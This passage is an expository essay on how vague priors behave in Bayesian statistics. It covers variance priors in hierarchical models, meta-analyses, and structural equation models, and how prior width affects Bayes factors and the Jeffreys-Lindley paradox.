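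The data usually determine μ well enough that any reasonable vague prior will do. The prior on τ matters more, and in applied work it is where vague priors most often mislead, because each group supplies only one noisy piece of information about how much groups differ. Ten thousand patients in five hospitals give good estimates of five recovery rates, but only five numbers from which to judge the variation between hospitals.

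### Why 1/τ gives an improper posterior

For the noise in repeated measurements, Jeffreys and Jaynes both used the prior 1/σ, which is flat on log σ. The matching prior for variation between groups is 1/τ, but it fails. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, explains why using data from eight schools that tested coaching programmes for the SAT, an American university admissions test scored from 200 to 800. The estimated gains ran from −3 to 28 points, with standard errors between 9 and 18. If all eight programmes had the same effect, chance would make the estimates differ at least this much about 70% of the time.

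A value of zero for τ therefore fits the data well. Relative to its value at zero, the likelihood of τ (averaged over μ and the schools' effects) is 0.80 at 5 points, 0.40 at 10 and 0.05 at 20. The prior 1/τ gives every tenfold range of τ the same mass. Below 1 point the likelihood stays close to its maximum, so each of the infinitely many tenfold ranges there adds nearly the same amount to the posterior, and the total is infinite.

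This problem does not arise with repeated measurements of one quantity. As Röver, Bender and colleagues (2020) point out in *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter*, two unequal readings mean that the noise cannot be zero, so the likelihood is zero at that value. But unequal group estimates are always compatible with τ = 0, because measurement error may explain the difference.

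### Inverse-gamma priors and the eight schools

Many analysts avoid the improper posterior with an inverse-gamma prior on the variance τ², written IG(ε, ε). Its density is proportional to

(τ²)^(−ε−1) exp(−ε/τ²)

with ε a tiny number such as 0.001, the value in the example programs for BUGS, long the standard Bayesian software. The prior is proper for any positive ε, and it makes computation easy, because once the group effects are known the posterior for τ² is inverse-gamma too.

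For small ε, this prior is nearly 1/τ, except that its density falls to zero once τ drops below about √ε. This cutoff removes the infinite mass near zero, and the amount that remains there depends on ε. The table shows results for the eight schools under several priors on τ, with a flat prior on μ.

| Prior | Probability that τ is below 1 point | Probability that τ is above 5 points |
|---|---|---|
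| Flat on τ | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| IG(1, 1) | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| IG(0.1, 0.1) | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| IG(0.01, 0.01) | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| IG(0.001, 0.001) | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| IG(0.000001, 0.000001) | 0.76 | 0.07 |

As ε shrinks, the prior looks vaguer, but the posterior concentrates more on small differences between schools. The programme with the largest measured gain, 28 points, has an estimated gain of 11 under the flat prior and 8.5 under IG(0.001, 0.001), close to the common average of 7.7. Before any data, IG(0.001, 0.001) gives a probability of 0.99 that τ is above 1 and 0.5 that it is above 10¹⁴⁹. The data rule out the extremely large values, and most of the remaining prior mass is near zero.

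Gelman notes that the IG(0.001, 0.001) prior would look the flattest of those he tried if plotted against log τ, so how flat a prior looks can't show which one has the least influence. He instead checks whether the posterior stabilizes as the prior gets vaguer. With eight schools and a flat prior on τ from 0 to A, the posterior hardly changes once A is large, but under an IG(ε, ε) prior it has no proper limit as ε shrinks. He therefore recommends starting with a flat prior on τ and advises against the IG(ε, ε) family.

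### Three schools

The flat prior on τ has the opposite weakness, a heavy upper tail in the posterior when there are few groups. With J groups, the likelihood falls roughly like 1/τ^(J−1) when τ is large. With eight schools the tail is thin, and the posterior probability that τ is above 20 points is only 3%. With three schools the tail falls like 1/τ², just fast enough for the posterior to be proper. With two it falls like 1/τ, and the posterior is improper. A flat prior on the variance τ² gives a proper posterior only with at least four groups.

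Gelman reran the analysis with only the first three schools. He had judged that τ could realistically be at most about 100 points, but the flat prior gave a probability of 0.14 that τ was above 100 and 0.27 that it was above 50. Overestimating τ means pooling too little, which leaves more noise in each school's estimate.

Gelman's remedy was a half-Cauchy prior, with density proportional to 1/(1 + (τ/A)²) for positive τ, which is nearly flat up to the scale A and declines slowly beyond it. He chose A = 25, somewhat more than he expected τ to be. The posterior probability that τ is above 50 drops to 0.04, and that it is above 100 to 0.005. Below about 20 points, this prior hardly changes the shape of the posterior. Gelman recommended priors of this kind when there are fewer than about five groups, and he regarded any non-informative or weakly informative prior as provisional. If the posterior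 makes no sense, the analyst knows something that the prior left out and should include it.

Polson and Scott (2012), in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter*, argued that the half-Cauchy should replace the inverse-gamma as the default wherever a proper prior is necessary. Preferences have since moved towards thinner tails. A post on Andrew Gelman's blog, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), favoured a half-normal prior of scale 1, the right-hand half of a bell curve centred on zero. That default assumes that the analyst has rescaled the data so that 1 is a large difference. On the SAT scale, it would give a 95% probability that τ is below 2 points, so the prior alone would pool the schools almost completely.

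The prior's tails matter less when there are many groups. *Evaluating Organizational Effectiveness in Multi-Site Randomized Trials via Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling* (2026) uses half-normal priors because its designs have at least 100 sites, enough to determine τ, and because the lighter tails make computation more stable. It mentions the half-Cauchy as the usual alternative when the data carry little information about τ.

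*National Versus Domain* (2026), a simulation of Australian employment surveys, found that using a much weaker prior on the variance between regions changed the coverage of 95% intervals by at most 1.5 percentage points. But under either prior, the intervals for single regions contained the true value only about 84% of the time. The estimated variance between regions was near zero in the simulated data, so the model pulled every region's estimate almost all the way to the common prediction.

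### Meta-analyses with few trials

Medical researchers face the same problem whenever they pool a few trials. In a random-effects meta-analysis, μ is the average treatment effect and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across trials. Many such analyses have fewer than five trials.

Lambert, Sutton and colleagues (2005) ran the best-known test of vague priors in this setting in *How vague is vague?*. They simulated meta-analyses of 5, 10 and 30 trials with three amounts of variation between trials, generated 1,000 data sets for each of the nine combinations, and analysed every data set with 13 priors that people had used or proposed as vague. Some were priors on the variance, others on the standard deviation or the precision (one over the variance).

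With five trials, the estimated variation between trials depended heavily on the prior. The estimates of the average effect were unbiased under all 13 priors, but their intervals varied in width and coverage, which could change the conclusion about a treatment. With 30 trials, the choice of prior mattered much less. When the true variation between trials was close to zero, estimates of it tended to be too high, especially if the analyst reported the posterior mean.

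Senn, in *Trying to be precise about vagueness*, objected that the practical example was problematic and that the priors were unreasonable in what they jointly implied about the average effect and the variation between trials. Analysts usually treat the two as independent, so a prior that allows enormous variation allows it even when the average effect is zero. The treatment would then have to help greatly in some trials and harm greatly in others. Senn's criticism makes the study a weaker guide to what a careful analyst would find, but its warning about defaults still holds because analysts were using priors like these.

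A small example shows how much the choice of variance prior matters. Suppose two trials estimate log odds ratios of 1.0 and 0.6 for a drug, each with a standard error of 0.4, and the prior on the average effect is flat.

| Prior on τ | Probability that the average effect is positive |
|---|---|
| τ fixed at 0 | 0.998 |
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 0.97 |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 0.93 |
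| Flat on τ | none, the posterior is improper |

Only the first of these exceeds 0.975, the threshold that matches the conventional one-sided test. The two trials provide little information about τ, so its posterior depends mostly on the prior. Under the half-normal prior with scale 0.5, the trials lower the median of τ only from 0.34 to 0.28.

Röver and colleagues, who studied meta-analyses of two to five trials, accept this consequence. They advise against both the flat prior and the inverse-gamma for such analyses, and suggest priors that are roughly flat near zero and then decrease steadily, such as the half-normal, half-Cauchy and exponential. The analyst should choose the scale by asking what a given τ would mean for the trials in question, and should expect the choice to affect the result. Within reasonable limits, they consider it safer to overestimate τ than to underestimate it,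 because a larger τ widens the interval for the average effect.

Other meta-analyses can also provide information about τ. *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) deals with genetic studies in which researchers have measured the effect of one gene on another in only a few experiments. Without a prior, the estimate of τ is often zero, as it would be for the eight schools, where the likelihood is highest at zero. Any proper prior on τ prevents this, and the paper uses one learned from the many other gene pairs whose effects vary between experiments. Gelman did something similar within a single agricultural experiment that had nine sources of variation. He gave their standard deviations a common half-Cauchy prior and estimated its scale from the data, which removed most of the implausibly large values that separate flat priors had allowed.

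### Structural equation models

Psychologists often use models with dozens of parameters, many of them variances. A structural equation model links observed scores, such as answers to a questionnaire, to unobserved traits such as anxiety, and then relates the traits to one another. Smid and Winter (2020), in *Dangers of the Defaults*, count the parameters in an ordinary example, with 15 questions that measure three traits:

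| Kind of parameter | Number |
|---|---|
| Loadings (how strongly each question reflects its trait) | 12 |
| Intercepts of the questions | 15 |
| Residual variances of the questions | 15 |
| Variances of the traits | 3 |
| Covariances between traits | 3 |
| Total | 48 |

A study with 100 participants, which many psychologists would consider respectable, has about two participants per parameter.

With samples this small, the usual method, maximum likelihood, may fail to converge or may estimate a negative variance. Bayesian software avoids negative variances, so researchers often switch to it and keep its default priors, which differ between programs. Smid and Winter report that Mplus gives each loading a normal prior with a standard deviation of 100,000, while blavaan uses 10. For variances, Mplus puts a flat prior on the variance itself, while blavaan puts a gamma prior with mean 2 on the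 standard deviation. If scores on a test marked from 0 to 100 have a true standard deviation of 15, the blavaan default gives a standard deviation of 15 or more a probability of about 1 in 1,800, though the same default is mild for scores on a five-point scale.

Simulations in *On Using Bayesian Methods to Address Small Sample Problems* (McNeish, 2016) showed that software default priors can give more biased estimates in small samples than non-Bayesian methods. McNeish wrote that with small samples, "the idea of non-informative priors is more myth than reality". *Bayesian Versus Frequentist Estimation for Structural Equation Models in Small Sample Contexts* (Smid, McNeish and colleagues, 2020), a systematic review of simulation studies, reached the same conclusion and found that only adding prior information reduced the bias.

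The most detailed comparison of defaults, *Prior Sensitivity Analysis in Default Bayesian Structural Equation Modeling* (van Erp, Mulder and Oberski, 2018), is less one-sided. It simulated data from 15 versions of a well-known model of industrialisation and democracy in 75 countries, with samples of 35, 75, 150 and 500. Each combination had 500 data sets, which were analysed with nine sets of default priors and with maximum likelihood.

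As the theory predicts, the prior that is flat on the logarithm of each variance, the counterpart of 1/τ, almost never gave a usable answer with samples of 150 or fewer. The inverse-gamma priors that approximate it did, but with 35 countries they had the largest bias and squared error, because the simulated posteriors sometimes jumped to extreme values. Their coverage was still among the best. With 35 countries, maximum likelihood had the least bias, but its intervals for variances were too narrow, and over the whole study more than half of its analyses produced at least one negative variance estimate. Priors with some settings, such as their spread, taken from the data had the smallest squared errors but poor coverage.

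No default performed best on every measure. Overall, van Erp and colleagues preferred the Mplus defaults, which put flat priors on variances, but stressed that they were imperfect. With 35 countries, for example, analyses using these defaults detected a nonexistent direct effect of industrialisation less often than the intended 5%, which suggests that the intervals were too wide. With 500 countries, most of the differences between defaults had disappeared.

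Part of the disagreement is about how to judge an estimate. In *On the Performance of Bayesian Approaches in Small Samples*, Zitzmann, Lüdtke and colleagues (2021) replied to the systematic review that bias may not be the most important criterion in a small sample, because estimates that are right on average can still be far off in any one study. They presented a Bayesian method that is somewhat biased but has a smaller average squared error than maximum likelihood. Stein's estimator had already shown that accepting some bias can reduce squared error. But a prior does this only if it pulls estimates towards sensible values, and a default with a standard deviation of 100,000 has almost no pull.

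Readers often cannot tell which prior a published analysis used. Van Erp and colleagues cite a survey of psychology papers from 1990 to 2015. Of the 167 empirical papers that used Bayesian regression techniques, 31% did not discuss their priors, and another 24% gave too little detail to reconstruct them.

### Priors centred on the true value

Simulation studies that recommend informative priors usually show large gains. In *Analyzing small data sets using Bayesian estimation*, van de Schoot, Broere and colleagues (2015) compared recovery from post-traumatic stress in burn patients who had and had not needed mechanical ventilation. They calculated that they needed 33 ventilated patients but had only 15, and collecting more would have taken years. In their simulations, maximum likelihood had too little power and poor coverage in very small samples, and only informative priors raised the power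 to an acceptable level. The smaller the sample, the more the result depended on the prior. Power that comes from the prior is valuable if the prior is right, but a prior that favours an effect also makes false positives more likely.

The size of the gain often reflects how the simulation was set up. Delfin (2023), in *Improving the stability of bivariate correlations using informative Bayesian priors*, simulated correlations between two measurements and asked how many participants a researcher needs for a 95% chance that the estimate has the right sign. For a true correlation of 0.2, the answers were:

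| Method | Participants needed |
|---|---|
| Non-Bayesian estimate | 66 |
| Weakly informative prior, centred on zero | 66 |
| Moderately informative prior, centred on 0.2 | 35 |
| Highly informative prior, centred on 0.2 | 10 or fewer |

The last two priors peaked at the true correlation, which no researcher would know. With ten participants, the highly informative prior gets the sign right mainly because it was centred on a value with the right sign. Its share of correct signs even fell slightly as the sample grew from 10 to about 100. A prior centred just as firmly on −0.2 would probably have given the wrong sign most of the time in the smallest samples. The weakly informative prior is the only one of the three that a researcher could have chosen without knowing the true correlation. It did not improve the share of correct signs, but it did make extreme estimates less common.

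The same caution applies to variances. Liu Liu (2025), in *Mode-Matched Inverse Gamma Priors for Variance Components in Bayesian Multilevel Models*, ran 162 conditions with 10, 30 or 100 groups and set the peak of each informative inverse-gamma prior at the true variance, which the paper calls a "best-case" scenario. The abstract reports less bias and narrower intervals than under flat or weak priors. In the detailed results, however, the weak prior IG(0.01, 0.01) matched the informative prior almost exactly on bias and error rates. The paper suggests this is because the weak prior peaks near 1, close to the true variance, but its own formula puts the peak at about 0.01. A likelier explanation is that in most conditions the data ruled out variances near zero, where this prior distorts estimates. A further test on real science scores used 30 schools and a prior drawn from the full sample of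 273, so that prior also relied on knowing the answer in advance.

Few of these studies measure how much a badly centred prior distorts estimates, but a rough calculation gives some idea. Suppose a researcher could observe the true effects of ten schools directly, and her prior on their variance carries as much weight as ten more schools but is centred on a quarter of the true value. Her estimate will then be about 62% of the true variance on average. With 100 schools it will be 93%. Real studies observe the effects with error, so the prior has more influence than this. Liu Liu also cites a 2023 study in which priors far from the true variances biased the estimates, though it used a normal prior on the variance, an odd choice that probably increased the bias.

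*Decision Theoretic Subgroup Detection With Bayesian Machine Learning* (2025) tested both priors that were too wide and priors that were too narrow, in simulated trials where researchers search for the patients who benefit most and then report an interval for the benefit. If the treatment works about equally well for everyone, the apparent best subgroup leads mostly by luck, and flat priors gave intervals with coverage far below the stated level. Narrow priors, which assume that effects differ little between patients, did well in that case but badly when the effects really did differ. The best results came from treating the standard deviation of the effects as unknown and giving it a half-normal prior with scale 2. The resulting intervals had the stated coverage whether the effects varied a little or a lot, because the data could determine how far to shrink the estimated effects.

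## Vague priors in hypothesis tests

Scientists often ask whether an effect exists before they ask how large it is. A Bayesian test of whether it exists compares the hypothesis that the effect is zero with the hypothesis that it is not. A vague prior on the size of the effect may be harmless when the analyst estimates that size, because the prior's influence fades as data accumulate, but the same prior may decide the result of the test.

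### One data set, three priors

Suppose a laboratory takes ten measurements of a drug's effect, each with variance 1. Their average is 0.62, which is 1.96 standard errors above zero, so a conventional two-sided test gives p = 0.05. The null hypothesis is that the true mean μ is exactly zero. Under the alternative, μ has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation τ.

The Bayes factor is the ratio of the probabilities (here, densities) that the two hypotheses gave to the data, and multiplying the prior odds by it gives the posterior odds. Under the null, the average x̄ of n measurements is normal with mean 0 and variance 1/n. Under the alternative, uncertainty about μ adds to the noise, so the variance is τ² + 1/n. Dividing the first density by the second, and writing z for √n x̄, gives

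Bayes factor for the null = √(1 + nτ²) × exp(−(z²/2) × nτ²/(1 + nτ²))

| τ | Bayes factor for the null | Probability of the null, starting from even odds | Posterior mean of μ under the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 46 | 0.98 | 0.62 |

The choice between these priors hardly affects an estimate of μ, but it would take someone testing whether μ is zero from mild doubt about the null to near certainty that it is true. Evans and Guo (2019), in *Measuring and Controlling Bias for Some Bayesian Inferences*, use the same numbers to show that a very diffuse prior favours the null, even though it seems to contain little information.

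Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox*, proves that for any result more than one standard error from zero, there is exactly one value of τ at which the Bayes factor switches from favouring the alternative to favouring the null as τ increases. Here it is about 2.04. For results closer to zero, the Bayes factor favours the null at every value of τ. The value of τ least favourable to the null here, 0.53, gives a Bayes factor of 0.47, so no normal prior centred on zero makes this result much more than two to one against the null.

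### Why a wide alternative predicts badly

With τ = 100, the alternative gives a probability of 0.92 that the average will be more than 10 units from zero. Its density at the observed 0.62 is therefore only 0.004, compared with 0.32 when τ = 1 and 0.18 under the null. Once τ is large, doubling it halves this density and doubles the Bayes factor for the null. This explains why, in the study of AI dialogues about conspiracy theories, the Bayes factor for no difference roughly doubled each time the analysts doubled the prior's standard deviation.

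For this kind of test, the Bayes factor for the null also equals the posterior density at zero divided by the prior density at zero, both under the alternative. Raising τ from 1 to 100 lowers the posterior density at zero only from 0.23 to 0.18, but lowers the prior density there from 0.4 to 0.004. An estimate uses only the posterior, but the test also compares it with the prior.

*Bayesian inference for psychology* (Wagenmakers, Marsman and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of the same effect without extreme priors. In the first 46 US presidential elections, the correlation between the winner's height relative to his closest rival and his share of the popular vote was 0.39. With a prior flat from −1 to 1, the Bayes factor is 6.33 in favour of a correlation. If the analyst rules out negative correlations beforehand, the posterior barely changes, but the Bayes factor becomes 12.61, because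 the prior density at zero has doubled.

An improper prior on the parameter being tested leaves the Bayes factor undefined. A flat prior over the whole number line can have any height c. The choice of c doesn't affect an estimate, but in the test c is the density of the observed average under the alternative and doesn't enter the null. The Bayes factor is therefore 0.18/c, which can take any positive value. The constant cancels when the prior is on a nuisance parameter that appears in both hypotheses. Kass and Wasserman report that Jeffreys generally kept his estimation priors for such parameters and chose a separate, proper prior for the parameter he was testing.

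### Jeffreys, Lindley and Bartlett

Wagenmakers and Ly (2021), in *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, quote a 1935 article in which Jeffreys noted that without any information about the possible range of a difference, no number of observations could establish that a difference exists. He later argued that if someone has seriously suggested that a parameter is zero, there is already some reason to think it is fairly small. A prior for testing should therefore concentrate near zero, even if a flat prior is suitable for estimation.

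Lindley (1957) made the problem famous in *A Statistical Paradox*, which kept the prior fixed and let the sample grow. Lindley gave the null a probability of one half, spread the rest evenly over an interval, and supposed that the result was always just significant at the 5% level, so that a test at that level would always reject the null. In his table, the probability of the null is 0.16 after 10 observations, 0.50 after about 300 and 0.95 after 100,000.

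M. S. Bartlett replied that Lindley had left out the width of the interval. With the width included, an infinitely wide interval makes the null certain whatever the data, which Bartlett called a "silly answer". Lovric argues in *What the Jeffreys–Lindley Paradox Really Is* (2025) that statisticians have often confused Lindley's effect, which comes from more data, with Bartlett's, which comes from a vaguer prior. The two look alike in the formula above because only nτ² matters once z is fixed. Taking a hundred times as many measurements raises the Bayes factor as much as making the prior ten times as wide.

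Lindley's effect is easier to defend than Bartlett's. With 100,000 measurements, an average 1.96 standard errors from zero is only 0.006, which is much closer to zero than to most of the effects the alternative allows. Jeffreys considered this a merit, because finding almost nothing in a thorough search should make us more confident that there is nothing to find. This reasoning doesn't justify Bartlett's effect, because there the data stay the same and only the analyst's prior changes.

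Jeffreys knew of one case in which the difference between his test and ordinary tests affected a decision. An apparent anomaly in the orbit of Venus, which would have contradicted Einstein's law of gravitation, was 3.5 times its standard error (p = 0.0004). The estimate was based on 12,319 observations, and Jeffreys's Bayes factor was about 6 in favour of no anomaly.

### Default priors for testing

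Statisticians later tried to set the width of the prior under the alternative by rule. For a normal mean, Jeffreys chose a Cauchy prior on the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation. Kass and Wasserman explain that he wanted a sample of identical non-zero measurements, which would imply no noise, to be conclusive evidence against a mean of zero. This requires a prior with very heavy tails, and the Cauchy is the simplest.

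A heavy-tailed prior still needs a scale. Jeffreys used 1, while a widely used default in psychology software is 0.707. For the ten measurements, these scales give Bayes factors of 0.81 and 0.70, but a scale of 100 gives 58. *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026) presents a fast way to calculate the Bayes factor for every scale up to 2. In one of its examples, the Bayes factor favors the null at all of these scales, which is more informative than a single default result.

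A second proposal is to give the prior as much information as one observation. In the example this means τ = 1, which gives a Bayes factor of 0.58. Kass and Wasserman recommend such a prior partly because, in large samples, the logarithm of its Bayes factor is close to the Schwarz criterion, which penalises each extra parameter by half the logarithm of n.

A prior worth one observation may, however, be far too vague. In the survey of attractive parents, a prior worth one of the 3,000 people would have a standard deviation of about 180 percentage points, though the difference cannot exceed 100. It gives a Bayes factor of 2.9 in favor of no difference. The weakly informative prior, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, gives 0.95, which better describes a survey too small to show anything. For Venus, a prior worth one observation would give a Bayes factor of 0.24 for no anomaly, or about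 four to one in favor of a real one, so Jeffreys probably allowed a wider range of anomalies.

Intrinsic and fractional Bayes factors start from an improper prior and spend part of the data to make it proper. An intrinsic Bayes factor uses a small training sample for this, calculates the Bayes factor from the remaining data, and averages over the possible training samples. A fractional one instead uses the whole likelihood raised to a small power b. The arbitrary constant c then cancels, and for a normal mean with a flat prior the result is

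Bayes factor for the null = exp(−(1 − b)z²/2) / √b

With b = 1/10, which amounts to using one measurement in ten to form the prior, the example gives 0.56. But the analyst has to choose b, and data used for the prior cannot support the null. Even if the measurements average exactly zero, the Bayes factor for the null is at most 3.2 with b = 1/10 and 1.4 with b = 1/2. Lovric adds that these methods solve Bartlett's problem but not Lindley's.

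Bartlett suggested narrowing the alternative as the planned sample grows, since researchers collect large samples when they expect small effects. Wagenmakers and Ly object that people also collect large samples because data are cheap or the topic is important. Also, if nτ² stays fixed, the Bayes factor for the null cannot exceed √(1 + nτ²), so no amount of data could strongly support a true null.

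The default priors agree reasonably well on the ten measurements, with Bayes factors between 0.56 and 0.81. Under all of them, a p-value of 0.05 is weak evidence here. They agree because they are all scaled to effects of roughly one standard deviation, but many real effects are much smaller.

### Small effects

Simonsohn (2015), in *The Default Bayesian Test is Prejudiced Against Small Effects*, made this complaint about the tests then spreading through psychology. The papers that introduced them note that users can change the alternative, but Simonsohn was writing about the majority who don't. In a later post on his blog Data Colada, he discussed a study that reported a Bayes factor of 4.2 and concluded that the data supported the null. He pointed out that the Bayes factor is an average over many possible effects, and asked whether the data favoured zero over a small effect.

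Suppose 100 measurements average 0.1, one standard error above zero. Against the alternative with τ = 1, the Bayes factor is 6.1 in favor of the null. But the data are equally probable under no effect and under an effect of 0.2, because 0.1 is halfway between 0 and 0.2. The Bayes factor favors the null only because the alternative includes many large effects that the data rule out.

Defenders reply that a Bayes factor compares whatever hypotheses the analyst specifies, so someone interested in small effects should specify them. With τ = 0.2, the Bayes factor in this example falls to 1.5, which is hardly any evidence. Wagenmakers and Ly also revive Jeffreys's argument that the spread of the alternative corrects for selection. If an analyst could pick the best-fitting effect after seeing the data, the Bayes factor would never favour the null. This is a good reason not to choose the alternative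 afterwards, but it does not apply to an effect of 0.2 specified in advance. The reply therefore supports the use of Bayes factors more than it supports the default prior.

### Measuring bias before the data arrive

Evans and Guo propose calculating, before an experiment, how often the chosen prior would mislead. They count an observation as evidence for a value if the data raise its probability, or its density if the quantity is continuous. The analyst calculates the probability of failing to find evidence for the null when it is true, and of failing to find evidence against it when the effect is just large enough to matter. The table uses 0.5 for that effect.

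| τ | Measurements | No evidence for zero when μ = 0 | No evidence against zero when μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.03 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.0002 | 0.10 |

With ten measurements and τ = 100, the test would almost always miss an effect of 0.5, so a result in favour of the null would mean little. Changing the prior to reduce one kind of error increases the other. Evans (2019), in *The Measurement of Statistical Evidence as the Basis for Statistical Reasoning*, therefore advises analysts to base the prior on knowledge of the problem and control both errors through the sample size.

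The calculation also quantifies Simonsohn's complaint. With τ = 1 and 100 measurements, the test fails to find evidence against zero in 56% of experiments when the true effect is 0.2. With 500 measurements, it fails in about 2%. The method requires a judgement about which effects matter. It also averages over data that might not occur, an objection Lindley raised to Jeffreys's rule. Evans and Guo accept this averaging when designing a study but not when drawing inferences from the observed data.

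### Estimating instead of testing

Some statisticians would abandon such tests. Wagenmakers and Ly cite Bernardo, who introduced reference priors, as one of those who came to prefer estimation because of the paradox. In psychology, Fidler and Cumming defended the same preference against advocates of Bayes factors in *Yes, but don't underestimate estimation* (2014).

An analyst who estimates an effect can still ask whether it is negligible. Suppose the laboratory regards any effect between −0.1 and 0.1 as negligible. After the ten measurements, the posterior probability that the effect lies in that range is 0.048 with τ = 1 and 0.039 with τ = 100, so the answer hardly depends on the width of the prior.

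But this stability depends on an assumption that a tester would reject, that a negligible effect is very unlikely before the data are seen. The prior with τ = 100 gives it a probability of only 0.0008. The measurements raise this about fiftyfold, to 4%, in line with the Bayes factor of 46. The tester, who starts with a probability of one half for no effect, ends at about 98% on the same evidence. Wagenmakers, Marsman and colleagues, following Jeffreys, make the related objection that asking how large an effect is presupposes that there is one.

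Lovric recommends testing whether the effect lies within a negligible range instead of whether it is exactly zero. The analyst must choose the range, but its width has a scientific meaning. Lovric maintains that this removes Lindley's conflict, because a conventional test of the same hypothesis would also accept a negligible effect in a very large sample. Wagenmakers and Ly argue that the conflict arises even without an exact null, whenever the prior under the null is more concentrated near zero than the prior under the alternative.

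Whether to assign a separate prior probability to exactly zero depends on the subject. Lindley's best example was genetic linkage, the tendency of genes on the same chromosome to be inherited together. Genes on different chromosomes have exactly zero linkage, and if there are n chromosomes of similar length, two randomly chosen genes lie on different ones with probability about (n − 1)/n. A geneticist who used a smooth prior would ignore this knowledge. Lindley conceded that cases in which the null is only approximately true, such as a treatment with very little effect, may be more common.
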